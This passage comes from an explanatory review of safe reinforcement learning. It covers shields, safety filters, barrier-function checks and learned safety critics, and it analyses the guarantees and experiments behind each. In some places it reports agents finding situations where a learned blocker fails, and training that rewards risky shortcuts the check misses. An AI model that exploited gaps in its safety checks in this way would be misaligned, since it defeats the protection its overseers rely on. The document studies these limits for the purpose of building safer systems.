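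A check can also rely on this induction without computing all of W. One of the filters that Oh and colleagues built for a simulated car tests each proposed action by simulating it, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy. If the car slows almost to a standstill in this test without a violation, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the car follows the fallback policy, which the previous test showed would bring it safely to a stop from its current state. The car therefore always has one verified safe action, provided that it starts with one, the simulation is accurate and a stationary car is safe.

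The proof for the shield makes similar assumptions:

- The agent starts in W. If someone switches the shield on when the tank is at 96 litres and the valve has been open for one second, it can't guarantee anything.
- The model includes every outcome that can really happen. If the inflow sometimes reaches 3 litres a second, a valve that opens at 93 litres can overflow the tank.
- The check knows the current state. A gauge that reads 93 litres when the tank holds 95 has the same effect.
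- The rule forbids everything that the engineers want to prevent.

If the environment does something that the model excludes, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action from then on. The game counts as won at that point, so every action leads to a winning state. The game is defined this way because no strategy could be safe against an environment that can do anything. Engineers who want protection after the model fails have to design it separately.

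### Blocking no more than necessary

A shield that allowed only one safe action in each state would be correct but useless for learning. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also prove minimal interference, meaning their shield blocks an action only if allowing it could make a violation unavoidable.

To see why, suppose the shield blocks an action, and that in a second environment every outcome the model allows has some chance of happening. The agent cannot distinguish this environment from the real one using what it has observed so far. Because the shield blocked the action, the model must contain a sequence of outcomes that leads to a violation however the agent responds. Violating a safety rule takes a finite number of steps, so this sequence has a probability above zero in the second environment. A shield that allowed the action therefore could not guarantee safety in every environment that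 fits the model.

The shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model, so a crude model still makes it block safe actions. If at least half a litre flowed out of the tank every second, three seconds with the valve open would add at most 4.5 litres, and the agent could safely open it at 95 litres. But if the engineers didn't know about this minimum outflow, the shield would still block opening the valve above 93 litres, because its model assumes the outflow could be zero.

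### Whether a check lowers the final reward

The agent should be compared with the best policy that never breaks the rule, even though some of the blocked actions might have earned a high reward. The agent is not supposed to break the rule either.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment and the shield as one new environment. Each state combines a state of the original environment with a state of the shield, and the only actions are those the shield allows. This new environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Any algorithm that provably converges in such processes therefore also converges with a shield.

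This requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. Suppose the valve is open and the tank is at 90 litres. The shield blocks "close" if the valve opened one second ago but allows it if the valve opened three seconds ago. An agent that sees only the level can't tell these situations apart, so the shield's corrections look arbitrary. For simpler rules, such as never hitting a wall, the environment's state is often enough. A replacement shield must also choose its substitutes by a rule that doesn't change over time, because otherwise the agent's environment would keep changing as it learns.

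The argument preserves a convergence guarantee that the learning algorithm already has. It applies to Q-learning with a table, which the agent in the lava grid uses, but many algorithms that use neural networks have no general proof of convergence to preserve. The argument also doesn't establish whether the best policy the shield allows is as good as the best safe policy.

Oh and colleagues prove that it is if the filter is perfect. They define Ω\* as the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with probability 1. It resembles W, except that it describes the real environment instead of a model. An action is safe in state *s* if every possible next state lies in Ω\*, and A_safe(*s*) is the set of these actions. A filter *f* turns each proposed action into an executed one, and it is perfect if, for every state *s* in Ω\*:

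1. *f*(*s*, *a*) is in A_safe(*s*) for every action *a*
2. *f*(*s*, *a*) = *a* for every action *a* in A_safe(*s*)

A filter that meets the first condition catches every unsafe action, and one that meets the second never flags a safe one. The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change over time. Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves Ω\* during training, and algorithms that converge without the filter also converge with it. If a trained policy earns within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, running it through the same filter earns within ε of the best safe policy's reward.

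The proof of this last claim compares two equations for *V*(*s*), the highest total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted. For an agent with the filter:

*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *f*(*s*, *a*)) + γ E *V*(*s′*) ]

where *s′* is the state that follows the executed action *f*(*s*, *a*) and E denotes an average over the possible next states. For the best safe policy:

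*V*(*s*) = max over *a* in A_safe(*s*) of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(*s′*) ]

As *a* runs through all actions, *f*(*s*, *a*) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the first condition excludes unsafe actions and the second includes every safe one. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options, and since each has only one solution, the values are equal. On square S of the lava grid, for example, the filter leaves "up", "down" and "left" unchanged and replaces "right" with "up", so the agent can still choose the best of the three safe moves.

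The theorem describes the end of training, not how long the agent takes to get there. It also does not guarantee that the policy is safe without its filter, and Yun and colleagues' quadrotor was unsafe without one.

The requirement of zero risk also limits where the theorem applies. If a drone could meet a gust of any strength, however improbable, no state would be safe with probability 1. Ω\* would be empty, so the theorem, which assumes that Ω\* is nonempty, would not apply. The theorem suits environments where engineers can put a firm limit on disturbances.

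Even where a perfect filter exists, it may be too hard to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. The observations in their two test tasks had 40 and 72 dimensions, so they had to use approximations. In those tests, the filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

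### When the check is too cautious

A filter that blocks some safe actions fails the second condition. The agent stays safe as long as it always has a verified action. Its algorithm can still converge, but only to the best policy that the filter allows, which may be much worse than the best safe policy.

How much worse the agent does depends on what it can no longer reach. In the lava grid, ruling out square B put the goal out of reach. In the water tank, suppose the engineers cautiously assume an inflow of up to 4 litres a second. Three seconds could then add 12 litres, so the shield would block opening the valve above 87 litres instead of 93. If the heater uses the least energy when the tank is nearly full, the agent can't keep the tank at the most efficient level.

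Experimenters cannot see this loss in the learning curve, because the curve levels off just as it would if the agent had found the best safe policy. They can detect it only by comparing the agent with one that has a less restrictive check or none.

A perfect filter can still be too cautious if the constraint allows an expected cost above zero. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a small environment in which the expected cost may be up to 0.5. The best policy takes a risky action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, but a conventional shield would always block that action.

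### Guarantees when the check makes errors

Their method, ProSh, is a shield for constraints of this kind that needs no model of the environment. It tracks a budget, the expected future cost that the agent may still incur. The agent proposes a probability for each action and the share of the budget that the action would need. A learned safety critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. If the proposal exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action the critic rates safest. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 0.5, the proposal needs 0.8 and the safest action needs 0.2. The shield then follows the proposal half the time and takes the safest action the other half, which brings the expected cost down to 0.5.

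The critic's estimates contain errors, and Δ stands for the largest of these over all states and actions. An error can let the agent overspend a little at every step. If each step adds at most Δ and later steps count for less, the overspending adds up to:

γΔ + γ²Δ + γ³Δ + … = γΔ / (1 − γ)

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give this slack when they discuss the critic's accuracy. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 becomes a slack of 0.99. Their theorem about the training algorithm gives twice as much, 1.98, because its proof allows for two errors at every step. The larger figure is safer to rely on. In their experiments, the discount factor for costs was 0.995, so the theorem's slack for an error of 0.01 would be 3.98, while the budgets were only 5 or 10.

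The guarantee is weakest at the start of training, when unsafe exploration is most likely. If each step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted cost can never exceed 100. An error Δ of 0.5 already gives a slack of 99, so the bound rules out almost nothing. A critic that has just started to learn could easily be that far off. Experimenters can't simply measure Δ, because it includes errors about states the agent has never visited. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite results under which Δ shrinks to zero given enough exploration or data.

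Random exploration weakens the guarantee further if it comes after the check. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues analyse an agent that follows the shield most of the time but takes an arbitrary action with probability ξ. If *c*_max is the highest cost of a single step, this adds up to:

ξ *c*_max / [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ)]

With ξ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1, the extra term is about 50. The formula also doesn't quite describe the paper's own program, which adds a small random number to every action after the shield processes it. The water tank shield avoids this problem as long as the agent makes its random choices before the check.

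Even with a perfect critic, ProSh limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. The proof that the agent can still reach the best possible reward covers only deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Learning without prior knowledge

All these methods either start with some knowledge of the danger or have to acquire it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that starts with no such knowledge and still has to learn to act optimally.

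An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard is modest in that an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it, since no other policy would do better from there.

To be optimal in every environment, an agent has to keep repeating every course of action for which the opportunity keeps arising. Suppose it stopped trying some course of action after *n* attempts. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but in which attempt *n* + 1 brings the maximum reward forever. The agent would never make that attempt, so it would fall short of the best possible reward there.

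Some of these courses of action may be deadly. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this upper limit is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing much of its power to act. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

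The proof assumes that there is no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever in the real environment, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for the three best-known agents of this kind.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, which was a failure by the standard of asymptotic optimality because he never found out whether he was missing something wonderful.

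The result does not mean that ordinary training runs end in disaster, because they are finite and common algorithms aren't guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. The result also doesn't apply to agents that give up this guarantee. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

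A shield avoids this problem by adding two pieces of prior knowledge, a model and a rule. The model identifies actions that could lead to a forbidden event, so the agent doesn't have to discover them by trying. The rule forbids the event regardless of any reward that might follow, so the agent never has to test whether the next overflow would bring endless reward. The agent then aims for the best safe policy, which may not be the best of all policies. The shield protects the agent only from events the rule covers. For example, a rule against collisions wouldn't stop a robot from locking itself in an empty room, where it could no longer learn about the rest of the building.

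The knowledge can also come from a person. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help when it expects to learn a lot by doing so. They prove that its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of asking falls towards zero. In a grid with hidden traps, where the mentor knew the traps but otherwise moved at random, Mentee let the mentor choose about 7 per cent of its steps and earned more than both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents. The proof does not cover safety when Mentee acts by itself, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still enter a fatal state if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

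## Experiments with a check built from a known model

The proofs do not establish how quickly a checked agent learns, how much reward it earns, or whether it learns to avoid danger or merely relies on the check. Researchers have studied these questions mainly in simulators, where the check's model usually matches the simulated world. Finishing such an experiment without a violation mostly confirms that the software does what the proof requires. The rewards, learning speed and number of corrections are more informative, because the proofs do not determine them.

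### The early shielding experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task. In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15 × 9 grid without bombs, it had to avoid the walls and a second robot that circled the centre. In both grids, the agent used Q-learning with a table and received a penalty for each violation.

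Only the unshielded agents earned negative rewards. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, though some of this may come from extra updates rather than from blocking. When the shield corrected an action, the agent updated its estimates for both the rejected action and the executed one. An agent that submitted three ranked actions could make up to four updates from a single step.

Penalties had mixed effects. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, but one without the large penalty did. In the larger grid, only one agent found the best path. It submitted three ranked actions and was not penalized for corrections.

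The driving task used a neural network in place of the table. A car had to circle a block clockwise, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away. This was enough because the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so a car heading straight for a wall can turn away well within 60. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended.

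In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke these rules and scored about as well as an unshielded one. In the water tank experiment, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it much faster.

The paper shows learning curves but does not report the number of runs or any intervals. This matters little for the violations, because the proof covers every run. But the proof does not cover the claim that shielded agents learn faster, and a few lucky seeds could produce the same curves.

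### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with ten seeds for every combination of method and algorithm. The two tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to keep a simulated quadrotor hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moved only in a vertical plane. Agents trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

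Before training, the researchers computed a set of states that plays the same role as the water tank's winning region, assuming that disturbances stay within a fixed range. Replacement, projection and masking all used this set, so differences between them came from how they corrected actions, not from the quality of the check. Replacement picked a random safe action, and masking rescaled the agent's range of actions to fit the safe range.

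They combined each method with five learning algorithms. Two were versions of PPO, one choosing from a continuous range of actions and the other from a fixed list. PPO learns only from its current policy's experience, while the other three algorithms, TD3, SAC and DQN, can also learn from older experience.

No checked agent violated the constraint. The unchecked agents violated it during training and continued to do so after their rewards had levelled off. When the researchers tested the trained quadrotor agents for 30 episodes, the unchecked agents had violation rates of 0.94 with continuous PPO, 0.95 with TD3 and 0.96 with SAC, but no violations with discrete PPO. Thirty episodes without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, which is still far below the other three rates. Once the agents were trained, the choice of algorithm and action space affected violations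 almost as much as the check did.

The next table gives average rewards in the quadrotor tests. Values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous PPO | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| Discrete PPO | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Replacement earned the most reward on average across the algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it partly because it is also easy to program. But projection did best with continuous PPO, and masking did slightly better than replacement with TD3. For someone who has already chosen an algorithm, the results for that algorithm are more useful than the average.

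Whether the check raised rewards also depended on the algorithm. Without a check, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC earned rewards between −0.86 and −0.90, far lower than any checked agent. Discrete PPO earned −0.11 without a check, better than any of its three checked results in the table. The check helped most where the unchecked agent had failed at both the task and staying safe.

During training, the checked agents earned more reward at the start and levelled off no later than the unchecked agents. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to choose from. But Krasowski and colleagues note that an unchecked agent may learn more about how the system moves by trying unsafe actions.

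Projection needed far more corrections than replacement. With SAC, the check changed 52 per cent of the agent's actions under projection and only 5 per cent under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues attribute part of the problem to projection choosing the nearest safe action, which lies on the edge of the safe range and often takes the quadrotor to a state where fewer actions are safe. The next proposal is then more likely to need correcting, and after a few corrections in a row the agent may have almost no safe actions left. A random replacement is more likely to return the quadrotor to a state with many safe actions.

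Projection also requires solving an optimisation problem at each correction, and small rounding errors sometimes left that problem without a solution. The program then had to reuse an earlier solution or call a fallback controller.

The rescaling method for masking continuous actions can only use a safe range with the same centre as the full range. Suppose a car can steer from −1 to 1 and the safe values run from −0.2 to 0.8. The largest safe range centred on zero runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the agent loses 60 per cent of its safe actions. The method did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

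### Four ways to record a corrected action

Krasowski and colleagues also tested the three ways of recording a corrected action, along with a fourth that stores two records at once. If the check in the lava grid replaces "right" with "up", which earns −1, and a correction costs 2 points, the agent stores the following:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | right | −1 |
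| Adaption penalty | right | −3 |
| Safe action | up | −1 |
| Both | right, and separately up | −3 for right, −1 for up |

The next table shows the results for replacement on the quadrotor. Each entry gives the average reward in the tests, followed by the share of steps in which the check intervened.

| Record | Continuous PPO | Discrete PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% | −0.15, 5% |
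| Adaption penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% | −0.15, 5% |
| Safe action | −0.43, 86% | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% | −0.15, 5% |
| Both | −0.36, 41% | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% | −0.16, 5% |

The choice of record made a large difference with PPO. Agents that stored only the executed action still needed corrections in more than 80 per cent of steps after training. PPO assumes that the actions it learns from came from its current policy, but most of these did not. The agent also had no data about its unsafe proposals, so its updates did not directly discourage them. The choice of record hardly mattered for TD3 and SAC, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

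With the naive record, "right" and "up" drift towards the same value, and the penalty prevents this. On average over all five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. PPO had the largest gains in the table, but with TD3 the penalty slightly lowered the reward.

A constant penalty was enough in this benchmark but may not be in others. In the larger grid of Alshiekh and colleagues, agents penalized for corrections settled on a worse path. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that an agent could avoid the penalty while neglecting the task. For example, a quadrotor that avoids corrections by staying far from every limit may never reach a target near one.

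Projection can disturb the learning calculation as well as the record. Many algorithms adjust a network by calculating how a small change in its output would change the reward. With projection, a small change in an unsafe proposal may not change the executed action, because the check moves both versions to the same point on the edge. The calculation is then wrong unless it accounts for the correction. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Gros and others, which found that Q-learning needs no change if the agent uses the naive record. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly need to include the projection in the calculation to learn stably. It is still unclear whether this is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

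### A shield that allows some risk

On a slippery floor next to lava, as in a wind of unlimited strength, an agent may have no action that is certain to be safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a shield that compares the risk of each action with a threshold. The risk of action *a* in state *s* is

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *p*_min(*s′*)

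where the sum covers all possible next states *s′*. *P* is the probability of reaching each one, and *p*_min is the probability of an eventual violation from there if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield masks every action whose risk exceeds the threshold. If that would remove all of them, it allows those with the lowest risk.

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross slippery tiles near lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in a direction that depended on the tile. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. The experiment compared agents trained without a shield to agents trained with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, averaging five runs for each. Both groups of shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward, but they kept falling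 into the lava throughout training. Judged by reward alone, they would have seemed to have learned the task well enough.

The shielded agents' falls are consistent with the shield's guarantee, because the threshold limits the risk of each action and not of the whole episode. The calculation assumes the agent will be as careful as possible after the current action, but at the next step the agent may take another small risk. If it takes 20 actions that each have a 1 per cent chance of ending in lava, its total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Limiting the chance of an accident in an episode to 1 per cent would require a much lower threshold or a shield that keeps track of the risk already taken.

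In the second experiment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent on a fixed patrol route. The threshold was zero, and the shield accounted for the worst move the opponent could make. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it well, so its reward stayed low and the number of times it was caught rose steadily.

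The unshielded agents in both experiments received a penalty for each violation, so they also had a reason to avoid violations. But the shielded agents had the advantage of a perfect model, because Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model automatically from the definition of the grid, which guarantees that the two match. This is convenient for researchers who don't know the formal language used to write such models, but it means that the experiments don't show how well the shield works when the model is slightly wrong. The software also has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small worlds.

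### Switching the check off

An agent can have a perfect safety record because it has learned what is dangerous, or because the check corrects every unsafe action it chooses. The simplest way to tell which is to switch the check off after training.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *CBF-RL*. Their check uses a control barrier function, which is a number *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. In their navigation task, *h*(*q*) is the gap between an agent at position *q* and the nearest obstacle or wall. The check passes a velocity *v* if

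∇*h*(*q*) · *v* ≥ −α *h*(*q*)

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes, so the rule limits how fast the agent can approach an obstacle. If α is 1 per second, an agent 2 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and an agent half a metre away at up to 0.5. If the closer agent proposes to approach at 1.5, the check lowers this to 0.5 and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. This is a projection that a short formula can solve without a search. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the agent closes at most 1 per cent of the remaining gap to a flat wall in each step, so it never touches the wall. Curved obstacles introduce a small error, which shrinks as the steps get shorter.

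Yang and colleagues also used the barrier function to define a safety reward, which penalizes the agent for violating the inequality and for proposing a velocity far from the corrected one. They trained four kinds of agent, with the check, the safety reward, both, or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random obstacle layouts. The table shows how often each kind reached the goal.

| Training | Check on during test | Check off during test |
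|---|---|---|
| Check and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Check only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Without the check, the agent that had trained only with it did worse than an agent that had never had one. The check had steered the first agent around every obstacle, so that agent had never been penalized for a collision and had little feedback from which to learn to avoid one.

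Almost all of what the agent retained from training came from the safety reward. Agents trained with the reward alone succeeded in 91.9 per cent of layouts, and adding the check to training raised this by only 0.8 percentage points, or eight layouts in 1,000, which could easily be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, the gap grew to about 4 points (91.7 against 87.6 per cent). The paper does not give the number of training runs per variant, so even this larger gap may partly reflect one lucky or unlucky run.

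The check helped most clearly during training. Both kinds of agent that trained with it learned quickly and avoided violations while they explored, which the safety reward alone, like any penalty, could not achieve. If the main concern is exploration, the check is therefore the essential part, and the reward makes it possible to remove the check later. But even for agents trained with both, switching the check off raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, which is a good reason to leave it on if the hardware allows.

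The agent trained with neither is a weak baseline. It lost 1 point for a collision and 10 for running out of time, so it had more reason to avoid delays than crashes. The safety reward, by comparison, had a weight of 100. An agent with no check but a much larger collision penalty might have done considerably better than 51.4 per cent, as Yun and colleagues' vehicle did when its penalty rose from 1 to 1,000.

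Alshiekh and colleagues had expected this dependence and required the shield to stay on after training. They noted that even a penalty for corrections doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

### Adding a check after training

Engineers can also train an agent without a check and add one before the agent is used. This is too late to make exploration safer, but it is sometimes the only option, for example when nobody wants to retrain a finished agent. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield which corrects actions after the agent has chosen them can be attached to a fixed policy, and that the agent needs no information about the shield.

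Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared the two options in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. In one example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. Every tenth of a second the player decides whether to hit it, but a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The player loses 1 point for each hit and 1,000 if the ball stops bouncing. An agent without a shield learned to keep the ball going with about 48 hits in two minutes, but its policy was still unsafe despite the penalty.

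An exact shield for such systems is usually impossible to compute, because they mix smooth motion with sudden events such as a bounce. Brorholt and colleagues instead divided the possible heights and speeds into small cells. For each cell and action, they simulated the ball from several starting points and noted which cells it reached. They then solved the resulting game in much the same way as for the water tank. The shield can be wrong if a starting point they didn't simulate leads to a cell they missed, so it isn't proven safe, though the shielded agents did well in statistical tests.

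In case studies, including two from industry, agents that had the shield throughout training outperformed agents that received it afterwards. An agent that trains without a shield may learn a plan that depends on forbidden actions. When a shield added later blocks those actions, the agent ends up in situations it has not learned to handle. An agent that trains with the shield learns the best plan the shield permits. In the quadrotor experiment of Yun and colleagues, agents also followed the target path more accurately if the check had been active during training.

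Researchers use the terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" in different ways. Brorholt and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active during learning and "post-shielding" for one added afterward. Pranger and Könighofer use "pre-shield" for a shield that masks actions before the agent chooses and "post-shield" for one that replaces the action the agent has chosen. Both of their shields can be active during learning.

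### Reading the state from images

In most of these experiments, the check received the exact state of the simulated world. The *Seaquest* agent saw only the game's screen, but its shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A check on a real submarine would have to get this information from instruments or from a program that interprets camera images.

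Krasowski and colleagues list this among the limits of the whole approach. The proof assumes that the check has the correct state, so engineers also have to verify the system that produces the observations. Nobody yet has a general way to do that for a program that recognises objects in images.

Suppose a camera can misjudge the distance to an obstacle by up to 20 centimetres. The barrier check of Yang and colleagues could subtract 20 centimetres from every measured gap, and its guarantee would still hold. The agent would have less room to move, as is usual with a cautious model. But if the camera fails to detect an obstacle at all, no fixed margin helps, because the check has no gap to subtract from. It would pass an action that leads straight into the obstacle, and its records would show no intervention or warning.

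Krasowski and colleagues' survey includes a method by Hunt and others for agents that learn end to end, from raw observations to actions. The method uses one monitor to check the agent's actions and another to check the model. The model monitor, a type Fulton and Platzer had used earlier for simulated cruise control, compares what has just happened with what the model allows. If a car ahead brakes harder than the model allows, the monitor flags the model as wrong. This can reveal an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, but only after an event the model ruled out, and that event may itself be the accident.

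## Experiments with a check the agent learns for itself

A check that has to learn from accidents is weakest at the start of training, when the agent acts almost at random and proposes the most unsafe actions.

Suppose an agent trains for a million steps and 5 per cent of the actions it proposes are unsafe. Without a check, it would carry out 50,000 unsafe actions. With a check that misses 1 per cent of them, it would still carry out 500. This hardly matters in a simulator, but with a real robot it could mean 500 crashes, which few laboratories could afford.

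Assuming a constant miss rate is also too optimistic. Suppose the agent makes 15,000 of its unsafe proposals in the first 50,000 steps, while the check still misses 40 per cent of them, which leads to 6,000 violations. It makes the other 35,000 later, when the check misses 1 per cent, which leads to only 350 more. Someone who tested only the finished check would measure a miss rate of 1 per cent and would not find out about the 6,000 early violations.

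The miss rate can rise again later, because it is an average over the unsafe actions the policy proposes. Suppose a check misses 0.5 per cent of unsafe proposals in familiar places and 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones. If 1.7 per cent of unsafe proposals come from unfamiliar places, the overall miss rate is 1 per cent. If the agent then discovers a new route and this share rises to 20 per cent, the miss rate becomes 6.4 per cent, although the check hasn't changed. At that rate, 50,000 unsafe proposals lead to 3,200 violations.

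Training can also steer the agent towards dangerous actions that the check fails to block. For example, cutting a corner close to a wall saves time, so it often earns more reward. The agent may give up this shortcut where the check blocks it, since proposing it gains nothing, but where the check misses the danger, the extra reward the agent collects before crashing encourages it to keep taking the shortcut.

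### A blocker trained on human decisions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) got the check's first training examples from a person instead of from accidents. A human watched an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and stepped in whenever it was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a second network, the blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it took over supervising the agent for the rest of training.

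When the catastrophes were easy to recognise, the blocker prevented all of them without holding back the agent's learning. With more complex catastrophes it prevented many but not all, and the agent found situations where the blocker failed. Saunders and colleagues also estimated that more complicated environments would require an impractical amount of human labour. A person has to watch until every kind of catastrophe has come close to happening, and rare kinds can take a very long time to appear.

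### A pessimistic safety critic

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety check that involves no human. The agent receives only a signal that it has failed, such as when a robot falls over. It uses these signals to train a safety critic, Q_C(*s*, *a*), which estimates the risk of taking action *a* in state *s*. To keep failures rare, the researchers make the critic overestimate danger.

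An ordinary critic learns by moving each estimate towards a target, which is 1 if the action led straight to a failure and otherwise the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The conservative critic adds a second term and minimises

α [ E_record Q_C(*s*, *a*) − E_policy Q_C(*s*, *a*) ] + ½ E_record [ Q_C(*s*, *a*) − target ]²

E_record averages over the actions in the agent's stored experience, and E_policy averages over the actions its current policy would choose in the same states. The first term pushes estimates up for actions the policy now favours and down for actions in the stored experience.

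If the critic is a table and the target stays fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the push:

Q_C(*s*, *a*) = target + α [ π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*) − 1 ]

Here π is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and β is the action's share of the record for that state. The experiments set α to 0.5. If an action makes up 20 per cent of the record and the policy now chooses it 40 per cent of the time, its estimated risk rises by 0.5. If the policy now chooses it only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate falls by 0.25. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average over the policy's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of individual actions. If the policy chooses each action exactly as often as it appears in the record, the critic isn't pessimistic.

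The agent uses the critic to filter its proposals. It draws an action from its policy and accepts it if Q_C(*s*, *a*) is no higher than a threshold ε. Otherwise it draws again. The threshold changes after each batch of episodes:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − *V*)

where χ is the failure rate the designers allow and *V* is the average number of failures per episode in the previous batch. If χ is 0.03, γ is 0.99 and 1 per cent of recent episodes ended in failure, ε is 0.0002. If 10 per cent did, ε is −0.0007. A correct estimate of a probability can't be negative, so the check should then reject every action.

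To avoid getting stuck, the agent stops after 100 draws. It then executes the accepted action with the lowest estimate, or the action with the lowest estimate overall if it has accepted none. Taken literally, this rule means the agent always executes the action with the lowest estimate of the 100, whatever the threshold.

This rule is cautious when the critic is accurate, but when the critic is inaccurate, the rule tends to select actions whose estimates are mistakenly low. Suppose 5 per cent of the draws are unsafe and 1 per cent of those get an estimate below that of any safe action. The chance that 100 draws include at least one such action, which the agent would then execute, is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Without a check, the agent would take an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a critic usually makes similar errors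 about similar actions, so the real figure should be lower.

### How many failures the critic prevented

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting with a controller that could already keep it standing still.

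They compared their agent with four others:

- a standard agent with no safety mechanism
- the same agent with a penalty of 10 for each failure
- Constrained Policy Optimization
- an agent with a safety critic that relied on 20 networks instead of the pessimistic term

The agent with the conservative critic failed least during training, and its rewards were similar to or higher than those of the other agents. Constrained Policy Optimization and the agent with 20 networks also came close to zero failures per episode, but later in training. The researchers report a reduction in failures of up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods. That figure is the best case across the tasks and comes from four seeds, and the paper gives the failure rates only as curves.

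Failures still occurred when the designers set the allowed failure rate to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them to the critic's errors early in training. They report that the failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. If one in ten of those episodes had ended in a fall, the robot would have fallen 50 times before the check worked as intended. A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed the agent's progress on the task.

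The comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from rejecting actions. The critic also affects the policy updates through a Lagrange multiplier, so the agent learns to propose fewer unsafe actions, and the comparison included no agent with this change but without the rejection step. It is also unclear how much the pessimistic term helps, because changing α from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference to performance.

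The paper includes a bound on the chance of failure after each policy update:

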